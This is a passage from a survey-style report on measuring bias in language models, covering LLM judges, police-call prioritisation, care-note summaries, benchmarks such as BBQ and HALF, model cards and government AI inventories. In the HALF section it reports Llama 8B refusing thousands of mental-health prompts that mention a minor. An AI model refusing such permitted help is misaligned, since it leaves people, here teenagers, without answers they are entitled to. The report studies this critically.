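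| Code generator replaces the user's service | Split: loss of human agency; lack of robustness | Split: loss of agency; extra work; economic loss |

The second coder could easily disagree, for example by treating self-preference as a lack of robustness, or as discrimination against rival developers. Catal and colleagues had good agreement when two of them independently identified the company whose service appeared in each of 400 pieces of code. They agreed on 373, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement on the table above would probably be lower, because code usually includes the name of the service it calls, while nothing in a judge's verdict indicates which category of harm it belongs to.

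Provider bias fits in both taxonomies, but under power and money instead of discrimination. The biases of LLM judges fit badly because Shelby and colleagues classify harm to people, and a wrong verdict when comparing two models may not harm anyone until someone acts on it. Researchers who study these judges have responded by making their own classifications. For example, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* sorts 12 biases into four categories.

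Judges may also have social biases, but the evidence so far is thin. When Lukassen and colleagues added a note that one of the assistants was, for example, Black or a refugee, about 3 in 100 verdicts changed, compared with 4 in 100 for a note that the assistant was a software engineer. They stress that this doesn't show the judges are fair, because identity normally shows through names, dialect or topic. Lai and colleagues started their program with five social biases instead of the usual seven, and it found almost no further social biases in three judges. One exception was "speciesism", which it found in a verdict about whether a pufferfish could hold public office. They conclude that judges are largely unaffected by social bias. However, the test set they used to validate biases covers general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where race or gender seldom matters to the answer.

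### Police calls with no obvious priority

Religion, gender and race are standard categories in any taxonomy of discrimination, so an assessor of software for police calls would know to test for them. Knowing which calls to test is harder. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 pairs of calls in English and Mandarin Chinese and had models give each call one of five priorities, from a report taken by telephone to an immediate response by specialists.

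In five pairs, one version added Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In another five, the gender of the caller, victim or suspect differed. In the last five, the caller either described the suspect as a Black man or did not mention race. Eleven models classified each version 30 times in each language, for a total of 19,800 classifications. Their instructions were to consider only what had happened and whether there was danger.

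Six of the pairs describe violence in progress, such as a stabbing in a park. The other nine describe unclear situations, such as an abandoned bag or someone following the caller home. The average difference between versions was 0.015 of a priority level for the violent calls and 0.207 for the unclear ones. The difference was at least half a level in 34 combinations of model, call and language, all involving unclear calls.

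The team appears to have noticed the division after seeing the results, so its very small p-values are weaker evidence than they look. The models also gave nearly every violent call the second-highest priority, and the highest is for rare, specialised emergencies, so a bias that made them treat an attacker as more dangerous could hardly have raised the priority. The division still makes sense, because the description of a stabbing is enough to settle the priority, while a man standing near a monument could be a tourist or a threat.

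Lukassen and colleagues found something similar in grading. In most of their tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts that decision models had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. Irrelevant details may therefore change close decisions in many tasks, while which calls are close is specific to police work.

The direction of the bias also depended on the call. Averaged over the models, a Muslim cue in English raised the priority of the abandoned bag by 0.39 of a level but lowered the priority of the man near the monument by 0.23, mostly because of a few models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the monument call's priority by two levels in Mandarin. When callers said that a Black man was following them, the average priority in English fell by 0.22. This harms the caller, who may wait longer for help, although general categories would suggest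 that the person harmed is the man the caller describes. In the bag call, the person harmed may be the man, because armed police are looking for him.

In the religion and race pairs, only one version contains a description, so part of the difference could come from adding any description at all. The grading study controlled for this with the note about a software engineer, and a caller who mentioned a white man or a green coat could do the same here. The gender pairs avoid the problem because both versions mention a gender. Testing in one language is also not enough. The average difference by gender was larger in Mandarin (0.154) than in English (0.079), while the difference by race was larger in English (0.109) than in Mandarin (0.055).

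### Care notes that sound more positive about women

Social workers in England record what older people can and cannot do for themselves, and care managers use such records to decide who gets help and how soon. Some services now use language models to summarise these records. A fair summary would mention the same needs in equally plain terms for a man and a woman in the same condition.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took descriptions of 617 people from a London local authority and made a male and a female version of each. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 and Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019.

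Rickman first measured how positive the summaries sounded. One of three sentiment tools gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original notes, so Rickman discarded it. The other two rated Gemma's summaries as more positive about women. An assessor who stopped there might conclude that Gemma was biased against men.

Counting words led to a different conclusion, that Gemma's summaries sounded more negative about men partly because they included more about the men's problems.

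| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The difference in physical health terms is under 5%, but individual summaries could differ greatly. In one, an 84-year-old man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The female version read, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A busy manager who read both would probably visit the man first. Rickman also checked whether Gemma invented illnesses for the men. The four models together invented a diagnosis only 18 times, so the differences came mainly from leaving out or softening women's problems.

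Llama 3 showed no significant differences. It may have had an advantage, because Rickman had used it to correct the notes and write the gender-swapped versions. Rickman also cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 than in other models when it summarised Wikipedia content, so this result may not apply to other kinds of text. Both newer models are small and more than two years old. The study is more useful for its method than for choosing which model to buy, and it did not measure whether anyone received less care.

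Gemma's description of the women is a representational harm, and the possible loss of care is an allocative harm, so an assessor would code this bias under both. Neither label alone would explain how a more flattering description could leave someone without help.

### What a longer description changes

Position bias, provider bias and summaries that understate women's illnesses all fit a category as broad as "unfair", so a developer might ask why a more specific description matters.

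In their provider-bias study, Zhang and colleagues tested several extra instructions meant to stop code generators from replacing users' services. They used a smaller set of requests, about half of them chosen because they had triggered replacements. Without an extra instruction, the seven models replaced the service in an average of 30% of responses. Asking for an answer from a fair and objective perspective raised the average to 44%, with an increase in every model, while telling the models to use the service already in the code lowered it to 10%. Some of the fall could be chance, since requests chosen for a high replacement rate tend to give a lower one the next time, but that would not explain the increase when the models were asked to be fair. Only a developer who has written down that the model should keep the user's service knows which instruction to try.

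Similarly, Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore the order of the answers, but the decision models still had a position bias. The bias disappears if developers ask each question in both orders and average the two probabilities, because each answer then comes first once. This doubles the number of queries and would not reduce self-preference.

"Educational bias" and "explanation bias" need only one name if a developer would test and repair them in the same way. Eticas uses a similar rule when it merges risks that auditors would always test together. The conditions of the police-call bias are clearly worth specifying, because they affect which calls a tester should write. A police force that knew only to check for religious discrimination could write 100 calls about stabbings and hostage-takings, find no difference, and then use the software on calls about abandoned bags, where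 the bias does appear.

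## Whether a general bias test predicts bias in use

A police force can test a model on the kinds of calls it will have to sort. The companies that make models can't do this for every use, so they often report the results of a general bias test instead. Google did this for its PaLM 2 models and Anthropic for early versions of Claude. Both used the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions that give almost no information about the people in them. A question might mention a girl and a boy and ask which is better at maths. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that keeps choosing the boy gets a worse score.

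Hardly anyone outside a laboratory would ask a chatbot the questions in BBQ. It is a *decontextualised bias test*, which uses artificial prompts rather than a realistic task to provoke biased answers. Such tests are cheap to run, and anyone can use them to compare two models. They would be very useful if a model with a good score also showed little bias when it screened CVs or wrote stories.

### An older result about word embeddings

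Researchers began checking this before chatbots were common. Developers of language software then often used *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. Words used in similar ways have similar lists. A tester can calculate whether the list for "engineer" is closer to the list for "he" than to the list for "she" without building any application.

In 2020, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the results of one such test, in English and Spanish, with bias in software that used the embeddings to work out whom a pronoun referred to or to detect hate speech. The test results did not correlate with the bias in the software, so a developer who chose the embeddings with the best score might have built a more biased product. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) cites this study and several later ones, which largely found that measurements of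 a model's internal workings are poor predictors of bias in use.

BBQ measures a model's answers instead of its internal workings, but its questions are still so artificial that Lum and colleagues doubted it avoids the problem. They call such evaluations "trick tests" and set out to compare them with tasks that people actually give language models.

### Bedtime stories, user personas and English exercises

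Lum and colleagues studied one kind of stereotype, the association of occupations with men or women. They tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM. The test covered 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men.

The researchers adapted three artificial tests from earlier work. One used 3,160 sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The model had to say whom "he" referred to, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to the right answer, the physician. They then repeated the question with "she". The other two tests used unfinished sentences such as "accountant is". For these, the researchers added up the probabilities the model gave to male next words, such as "his" or "boy", and did the same for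 female words.

For the realistic tasks, each model wrote three kinds of text about each occupation:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job
- a persona, which is a short profile of an imaginary user that product designers can work with
- a simple paragraph for someone learning English

Lum and colleagues chose these tasks because stories might affect which jobs children think are open to them, and personas might affect whose needs designers consider. Each Llama model wrote 30 texts for every combination of task and occupation, and each Flan-PaLM model wrote 64. The researchers classed a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and as female otherwise. They dropped texts with no gendered pronouns, so a model that usually called the child "they" would be judged only on its remaining stories.

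They summarised the results with three measures:

$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o \left|p_o^m - p_o^f\right| \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o \left(p_o^m - p_o^f\right) \qquad \text{stereotype} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o \left(p_o^s - p_o^a\right)$$

Here *O* is the number of occupations. For each occupation *o*, $p_o^m$ and $p_o^f$ are the shares of male and female texts, $p_o^s$ is the share that matches the job's most common gender, and $p_o^a$ is the share that does not. The artificial tests use the same formulas with probabilities instead of shares, and average the stereotype measure over sentences instead of occupations. A score of 0 is best on all three measures.

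Suppose two models write stories about future carpenters, who are mostly men, and future nurses, who are mostly women. The numbers are invented.

| | Carpenter stories about boys | Nurse stories about boys | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

For Model A, the male share minus the female share is 0.8 for carpenters and −0.6 for nurses. The average is 0.1, or 0.7 if we ignore the minus sign. Both differences are in the stereotypical direction, so the stereotype score is also 0.7. Model B hardly ever writes about a girl, but it makes nurses male as often as carpenters, so its two stereotype differences cancel out and it gets a perfect stereotype score. A company that used only one of these measures could choose either model as the less biased, depending on the measure.

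Among the Llama models, the 13-billion-parameter version had the least bias on all three artificial tests. On the realistic tasks, it had the least bias in only two of nine comparisons (three measures on each of three tasks), namely skew in the bedtime stories and neutrality in the English exercises. A model picked at random from the three would come first in three of the nine on average. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar.

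Results from the realistic tasks did not agree well with each other either. The model with the least skew in bedtime stories did not have the least skew in personas, even though both tests used the same occupations, formula and counting method. Replacing BBQ with a bedtime-story test as the new general test would therefore be a mistake.

The study is small. All nine Llama comparisons involve the same three models, so they are not independent evidence, and the difference between two wins and three means little. The models are several generations old, and the tests covered only men and women. Lum and colleagues wrote the realistic prompts themselves without a systematic review of what users type, and they did not measure any effect on a child or a designer.

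In the version published in July 2025, also called *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) reported no significant correlation between the standard tests and the longer texts. With only seven models, as in the first version, a correlation would have to reach about 0.75 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate relationship. They are suitably more cautious than in the first version, describing the writing tasks as a step towards realistic testing and saying there may not yet be evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as a substitute.

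Artificial tests may predict poorly partly because their sentences give so little context. *COBIAS* (Govil, Jain and colleagues, 2024) discusses a pair of test sentences that say everyone knows a religious group can't be trusted, one about Jews and the other about Christians. Neither indicates who is speaking or what the group can't be trusted with. The team had language models add different contexts to 2,291 such sentences, and measured how much the additions changed the probability that a model gave to the words. They treat a sentence as a reliable test if the additions make little difference. They say that higher scores mean greater reliability, but their printed formula gives higher scores to sentences whose probability changes more. Their ranking of benchmarks therefore needs checking, but their objection that the sentences lack context is reasonable. Guey and colleagues also showed,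 with their police calls, how much the details of a situation can matter.

### Eight models in nine fields

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) looked beyond gender and occupation. They tested eight models on 12 datasets from nine application areas, mostly by changing details about a person and checking whether the output changed. For recruitment, they paired 500 anonymised CVs from a real job site with advertisements, added phrases such as "Arab female", and asked each model to admit or reject the candidate. For law, they compared how accurately the models identified human rights violations across groups of applicants, such as those of different ages.

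Some of the test material is unrealistic. The medical questions come from exams, the translation test uses artificial sentences about occupations, and the datasets for general chatbots include BBQ itself. But all 12 tests were run on the same models, so the results can show whether models that score well on one test tend to score well on another.

The team converted each raw result to a score between 0 and 1 that depends on how the other models did. In recruitment, for instance, Claude 4 reversed its decision for 9.1% of the altered CVs. The average for the eight models was 18.1%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Claude 4 was therefore 0.92 standard deviations below the average, and the formula turns this into a fairness score:

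$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.92}} \approx 0.71$$

Each model's score depends on which other models it is compared with, so Claude 4's score does not mean that it is 71% fair. DeepSeek V3 reversed 17.5% of its decisions but still scored 0.51, because three small Llama models did about as badly or much worse. Without those three in the comparison, DeepSeek would score 0.13 for the same decisions.

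The scores can also make small and large effects look alike. GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 on a dataset about the causes of mental health problems, because mentioning a person's gender, age or origin reduced its accuracy by two or three points while most of the other models changed less. Llama 8B scored almost the same, 0.12, on another mental health dataset, where its accuracy fell by 35 points when the prompt said that the person was a minor. It fell mainly because the model refused to answer thousands of prompts. Mekky and colleagues attribute such refusals to inconsistent safety filters. The refusals are still a bias if the system is supposed to help people of all ages, since a teenager who gets no answer is worse off.

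### An error in the comparison of weighted and unweighted scores

Mekky and colleagues combined the 12 scores into an average that gives more weight to fields where bias does more damage. Medical, legal, recruitment and mental health datasets have a weight of 3. Education, recommendation and translation have a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots have a weight of 1. The team reports that the resulting ranking differs considerably from the unweighted one. Claude 4's lead shrinks from 16 points to 2, and GPT-4.1 falls from second place.

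The printed unweighted averages are wrong, however. The plain mean of Claude 4's 12 scores is 60.9 out of 100, but the paper gives 76.3. For GPT-4.1, the mean is 48.6, but the paper gives 60.3. In all eight cases, the printed figure matches the model's BBQ score multiplied by 100, so someone most likely copied the BBQ column where the averages should be.

| Model | BBQ score | Printed as "unweighted" | Recalculated plain mean | Weighted score |
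|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 0.76 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 60.3 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.57 | 56.8 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| o4-mini | 0.55 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.55 | 54.6 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| Llama 8B | 0.38 | 38.2 | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3B | 0.37 | 36.9 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama 1B | 0.23 | 22.9 | 42.5 | 43.3 |

With the correct means, the weights change very little. GPT-4.1 stays fifth. Only two pairs of models swap places, o4-mini with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 8B with Llama 1B, and both pairs were already nearly tied.

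The mistaken comparison is still relevant to whether a general bias test predicts bias in use, because it compares such a test with an average across many uses. A company that chose by BBQ alone would have ranked GPT-4.1 as the second fairest of the eight models and GPT-4.1-mini below it, although GPT-4.1-mini did eight points better on that average.

### Where BBQ agreed with other tests

An average can hide fields where BBQ predicts bias well. The correlations below, on a scale from −1 to 1, are based on scores that Mekky and colleagues published. A positive value means models with good BBQ scores tended to do well on the other dataset too.

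| What the other dataset tests | Correlation with BBQ |
|---|---|
| Decisions on CVs | 0.88 |
| Medical exam questions, with the patient's gender or ethnicity changed | 0.78 |
| Gender in translation | 0.75 |
| Film recommendations | 0.54 |
| Mental health: sources of stress | 0.46 |
| Mental health: cause of a problem | 0.10 |
| Completing the beginnings of sentences | 0.10 |
| Choosing explanations for learners | 0.09 |
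| Medical exam questions with misleading hints | −0.01 |
| News summaries | −0.49 |
| Human rights cases | −0.86 |

With eight models, a correlation is statistically significant only if it is above about 0.71 or below about -0.71. Three of the positive correlations are significant, and the result for CVs is the best evidence here that a general test can predict bias in use. Claude 4 had the best BBQ score and reversed the fewest hiring decisions, while Llama 1B had the worst score and reversed 37% of them.

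Most of this agreement comes from the gap between the three small Llama models and the other five. Among those five, the correlations for CVs, gender in translation and patients' details all drop to around 0.3. Five models are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but an employer choosing between GPT-4.1 and o4-mini would have little reason to rely on BBQ. GPT-4.1 scored better on BBQ, but o4-mini reversed slightly fewer hiring decisions.

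The negative result for human rights cases has a different cause. The Llama models were so inaccurate that they did about equally badly for every group, and the fairness score measures only the difference between groups. When the researchers grouped cases by the country accused, Llama 8B averaged 24.8 out of 100, while GPT-4.1 scored 53.8 for its worst group of countries. Llama 8B still got the higher fairness score, 0.78 against 0.33, although someone preparing a case in that group would be much better off with GPT-4.1. Fairness scores therefore need to be reported with accuracy scores, even when the task is realistic.

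### Who should set the weights

The weights made little difference to this set of models, but they could matter with a different set. Mekky and colleagues justify them by asking whether the harm can be undone, whether the people affected are vulnerable, and how quickly the harm occurs. A delayed cancer diagnosis may be irreversible, whereas a pupil who gets an unsuitable explanation will have other teachers. The team says the weights involve value judgements and invites users to change them.

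Some of the weights are debatable even on the team's own criteria. Education gets a 2, although the team cites the European Union's AI Act, which treats decisions about access to education as high-risk. General chatbots get a 1 because people supposedly understand their limits and can look elsewhere, but a voter could still be harmed by trusting a wrong registration deadline. Mekky and colleagues do say that the weight depends on more than the field. Translation, for example, would move to the highest level if the text were an asylum application.

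The final score also implicitly weights each field by its number of datasets. Medicine and mental health have two datasets each and count for 22% apiece, while recruitment and law have one each and count for 11% apiece. The argument about severity doesn't justify giving a biased medical answer twice the weight of a biased court judgment.

The team expects hospitals, schools, platforms and regulators to have different priorities. That list omits patients, pupils and job applicants, who have the most to lose. A hospital that wants a model for one purpose doesn't need the average. It would learn more from the medical results, and more still from a test on its own patients' records. The weighted score better suits an organisation that has to choose a single model for many jobs, and that organisation should ask the people affected before it decides whose harm counts three times as much.

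### The same stereotypes in seven formats

BBQ's multiple-choice format may also be part of the problem. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model shows the same stereotype when the question takes a different form. They gave each of seven models about 45,000 prompts, covering seven tasks and nine types of bias, including caste, accent and political party. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety products, so they have a commercial interest in finding standard tests inadequate.

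Some of the tasks make the choice between groups obvious, such as asking whether a man or a woman should lead a team, while others are less direct. In one of the team's examples, a model refuses to say which of two castes should lead a temple committee, but picks "Brahmin", the highest caste, to fill the gap in a sentence about someone "considered pure and sacred". The stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model makes the stereotypical choice. A score of 0.5 means no overall preference.

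According to the paper's summary, models resist stereotypes when the test is obvious and reproduce them when it isn't, with differences of up to 0.43 between tasks. But GPT-5.4-mini, the model with that difference, showed more bias on the obvious decisions (1.00) than when completing sentences (0.574). Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the summary better, since it scored 0.156 when asked which of two scenarios was more plausible, another of the obvious tasks. Bias varied with the task, but neither kind of task reliably produced more of it.

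Part of the 0.43 gap depends on how the team counted refusals. The score excludes them, and GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the obvious decisions but only 1.6% of the sentence completions. As a share of all prompts, it made the stereotypical choice in at most 77% of the decisions and 56% of the completions, which roughly halves the gap. The scoring methods also differed. Software scored the decisions by matching words, while GPT-5.4-mini judged the completed sentences, including its own. Its judgments agreed well with people's, but lenient grading of its own sentences could have widened the gap.

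The models also refused negative prompts more often than positive ones. In the gap-filling task, they refused 8.7% of negative prompts about caste and 1.0% of positive ones. For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. When they did answer, they nearly always made the stereotypical choice, whether the prompt was negative or positive. A test with only negative prompts would therefore make the models look more careful than they are. Positive stereotypes could do as much harm in a real application, for example if software that writes job references kept calling applicants from one caste "refined" and never used the word for applicants from other castes.

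Most of the seven tasks are also artificial. The study is good evidence that one general test cannot predict the result of another. This makes it less likely that either predicts bias in use, but the study did not test that directly. Giskard (2026), which also sells AI tests, came closer by having 23 models write 650,000 stories in ten languages. The models often put associations into their stories that they later rated as harmful. If this finding is right, a model's ability to recognise a stereotype is weak evidence of what it will write. The harmful stereotypes also differed between languages, so a test in English could miss those in a Hindi story.

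### Personas from newer models

Lum and colleagues tested older models on tasks that included generating personas. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) collected 10,000 personas from each of 12 newer models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. Their prompt asked for "diverse user profiles" with eight characteristics. They then measured how strongly each of name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation was associated with each of social class, education, occupation and main interest, which gives 16 combinations.

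Their measure is based on *Cramér's V*, which shows how far two characteristics depend on each other:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \times \min(k-1,\ r-1)}}$$

Here *n* is the number of personas, and *k* and *r* are the numbers of categories for the two characteristics. Suppose a model invents 50 men and 50 women, and half of these 100 personas are engineers and half are teachers. If gender made no difference, we would expect 25 personas in each of the four combinations of gender and job. If the model makes 40 of the men engineers and 40 of the women teachers, each group differs from the expected number by 15. χ² is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the expected number, so it is 4 × 15² / 25 = 36, and *V* is √(36/100) = 0.6. Cao and colleagues then rescale the result so that 1 marks the threshold for a very strong association.

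Of the 12 models, GPT-4o had the lowest average over the 16 combinations, at 0.678, and GPT-4.1 mini had the highest, at 0.969. GPT-5 averaged 0.950, so newer models were not reliably less biased. But even within this one task, the average is a poor guide to which model to use. GPT-5 linked ethnicity to occupation much more strongly than GPT-4o did (1.368 against 0.796), but it linked gender to social class less strongly (0.398 against 0.542). A design team worried about women always appearing as poorer customers would have reason to choose GPT-5 despite its higher average.

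Cramér's V does not indicate whether an association follows a stereotype or reverses it, so a model that made most of its engineers women would score just as badly as one that made most of them men. Like Lum and colleagues' stereotype measure, it can also miss a shortage of women that is the same in every job. The word "diverse" in the prompt probably affects the results too, and a designer who leaves it out may get a different mix of people. Cao and colleagues' study adds to the evidence that bias varies within a task, but does not show whether BBQ would have predicted it, because they did not compare their results with a general test.

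### What general tests are still good for

The hiring results suggest that BBQ can help rule out weak models. An employer choosing among eight models could have used it to drop the three small Llama models before paying for a realistic test. But this use of BBQ depends on the task. In human rights cases, those three models had the smallest gaps between groups, so only their poor accuracy would have justified dropping them.

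A general test can also warn a developer that an update has changed a model's behavior. If a chatbot does worse on questions about disability after an update, the developer knows which conversations to examine first. The questions don't have to resemble real use closely for this, because the developer is comparing the model with its previous version and will investigate before deciding anything. An unchanged score is less informative, because the new version may still behave differently in a task the test doesn't cover.

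General tests with broad coverage can also suggest what to look for in an application. Kumar and colleagues found a stereotype score of 0.727 for caste and 0.606 for race. The margins of error overlap, so caste bias may not be the stronger of the two, but a company that screens job applicants in India would still have good reason to add surnames associated with different castes to its own test.

The least justified use of a general bias test is to treat a good score as proof that a model is fair enough for a particular job. Testing the model on the job itself may not take much more work. A publisher of bedtime stories could repeat Lum and colleagues' test with 40 occupations and 30 stories for each, or 1,200 stories per model, and have software count the pronouns. If every story had a gendered pronoun, the margin of error for the skew would be at most about 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, which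 is precise enough to detect a model that writes mostly about boys. Someone would still have to read a sample, because a model could write 600 stories about girls and 600 about boys but include adventures only in the boys' stories. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found striking differences between AI-written stories about girls and those about boys.

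## What happens when risk documents are filled in, by people and by software

A publisher who discovers that a model gives all the adventures to boys might want to warn the model's other users. Such warnings usually go in the model card. On Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, anyone can upload a model and write a card for it, so the site is a good place to see what developers record voluntarily.

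### Half a million model cards

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues downloaded all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 for *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025). They searched for terms such as "limitations", "bias" and "misuse", and found a section on risks in 64,116 cards, or 14%. About 85% of these sections had no substance. In 52,983 of those, the developer had left the template's request for details about risks unanswered, and most of the rest just referred readers to another card. Only 9,668 cards, or 2% of the total, mentioned an actual risk.

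Many of those developers had copied the text from someone else's card. After removing copies, the team had 2,672 cards. A language model extracted the individual risks, and the researchers merged similar ones, which left 2,863 risks. Some are too vague to use, such as "makes mistakes". Others are specific enough to test, such as poor performance on one language or one emotion. The railway company that sorts complaints would want to know if its model was bad at recognising fear.

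The team also compared these cards with 32,111 from October 2022 and reported that the share with a risk section had fallen from 17% to 14%. Excluding empty sections, the fall was much steeper, with the share of cards that mentioned an actual risk dropping from 13% (4,179 cards) in 2022 to 2% in 2024. The number of such cards more than doubled, but the total number of cards grew fourteenfold.

These percentages count a student's experiment the same as a model that thousands of companies use. Popular models have better cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) checked 18 of them and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covered about 98,000 models and found an entry on safety risks for 10% and one on technical limitations for 17%. It found no test metrics for any model, but its software probably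 missed some entries, since *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found test metrics in over 90% of 100 cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* also found that risks get less attention than technical details. Cards often mentioned bias, safety and limitations, but rarely in any depth.

### What developers warn about and what reaches the news

Rao and colleagues compared the developers' warnings with the 967 risks then in the MIT repository, which come from researchers' frameworks, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. They sorted all three sets by the repository's seven domains.

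| Domain | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity; system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

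The first row combines two domains, and its figure for researchers is what remains after subtracting the other five. Discrimination and toxicity alone made up 44% of developers' warnings and 27% of incidents.

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers have a blind spot for malicious use. They may be right, but the format of the cards probably contributes to this result. Developers often write their warnings under a heading that names bias, and someone who uploads a general model may not know who will use it. One card for a video model warns that it "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to fraud with fake videos, but the warning doesn't mention fraud or anyone it could hurt. The comparison also counts repeated warnings, so a sentence about bias that 300 developers copied counts 300 times.

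The incident figures do not measure how often each harm occurs. Volunteers compile the database from news reports, which seldom cover biased decisions. The percentages also depend on each other. If 27 of 100 incidents concern bias, and journalists report 100 more scams the next year, bias then accounts for 27 of 200, or under 14%, although just as many people have suffered from it. The database does not record how often people used each system either, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from it. A developer therefore cannot conclude from the table that warnings about bias are excessive.

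Rao and colleagues reason similarly about researchers. They consider researchers' interest in socioeconomic harm forward-looking, because such harm develops slowly and rarely makes the news.

### How the choice of categories changes the totals

The team also sorted the same developer-reported risks with the taxonomy from Weidinger and colleagues, which has six categories and none for system failures. Over 62% of the risks fell under "representation and toxicity", compared with 44% under "discrimination and toxicity" in the MIT scheme.

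The increase came from risks that fit no other category. The language model that sorted the risks was instructed to put each one in one of the six categories, and the team reports that those it could not clearly classify all ended up under representation and toxicity. A warning that a model can't handle long texts could therefore count as a harm to a social group. The privacy code on Derczynski and colleagues' prompt-extraction card is the same kind of forced fit, but this one probably affects hundreds of entries. A funder who saw only the 62% might conclude that developers already give bias plenty of attention. An "other" category would have prevented this problem, and the team sensibly bases its main comparison on the MIT scheme.

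### Blank answers on government forms

Developers on Hugging Face can leave a card blank without consequences, but American federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses. They must also answer questions about risk for each "high-impact" use, meaning one that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared the inventories from 2023 to 2025. In the 2025 inventory, agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 of the high-impact uses already in operation, or 44.9%. The Department of Veterans Affairs left 94 of the 102 blanks, so the figure mostly reflects one department's practice.

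Answers in risk documents aren't always informative. For a résumé screening tool already in use, the Department of Homeland Security wrote that "potential impacts will be identified during AI Impact Assessment." The Department of Justice repeated one sentence to explain why each of 32 uses was not high-impact.

Agencies can also avoid the questions by reclassifying a use. Das and colleagues traced 272 uses that agencies described in 2024 as affecting rights or safety. By 2025, 44 of them were no longer classed as high-impact, so the agencies did not have to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals. For 28 of these, the rules did not require a reason, and agencies gave none for 18. Some of the changes may be correct, but outsiders can't tell which. PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classed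 it as high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

Useful answers can also disappear from one inventory to the next. In its 2024 inventory, Veterans Affairs reported that its Care Assessment Needs Score used patients' race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. The answer to the same question is blank in 2025, so the 2024 inventory is more useful to someone who wants to test the score for bias.

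A completed assessment can be just as unhelpful when the public sees only that it exists. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch city's public register of algorithms. The entry for a tool that helps caseworkers decide who can receive welfare benefits is marked "Yes" for whether the city has assessed the effects on fundamental rights, but gives no results. The city let the researchers read the assessment, in which staff had responded to a request for error measures by writing that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The researchers found no evidence of rights violations, and think the staff probably lacked the expertise or time to answer properly. But even an applicant who obtained the assessment would get no help from it in arguing that the tool makes mistakes.

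### LITMUS, a program that writes risk cards

If people leave the forms blank, software could fill them in. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes a risk from the MIT taxonomy and a description of a planned use, then looks for evidence that the risk applies. The IBM Research team adapted a method for checking facts in AI-generated text.

1. LITMUS joins the use and the risk into a claim, such as "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation is a risk in AI-powered vehicle speech-command systems".
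2. A language model splits the claim into smaller ones, each about one part of the use.
3. The program searches the web for pages relevant to each smaller claim.
4. It estimates from those pages how likely each smaller claim is to be true, and counts the claim as supported if it is more likely true than false.
5. It divides the number of supported claims by the total. If the result is above 0.5, the verdict is "supporting", and otherwise "contradicting".

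For the speech commands, LITMUS produced two smaller claims and found support for both, so the result was 1. If it had found support for only one, the result would have been 0.5 and the verdict "contradicting".

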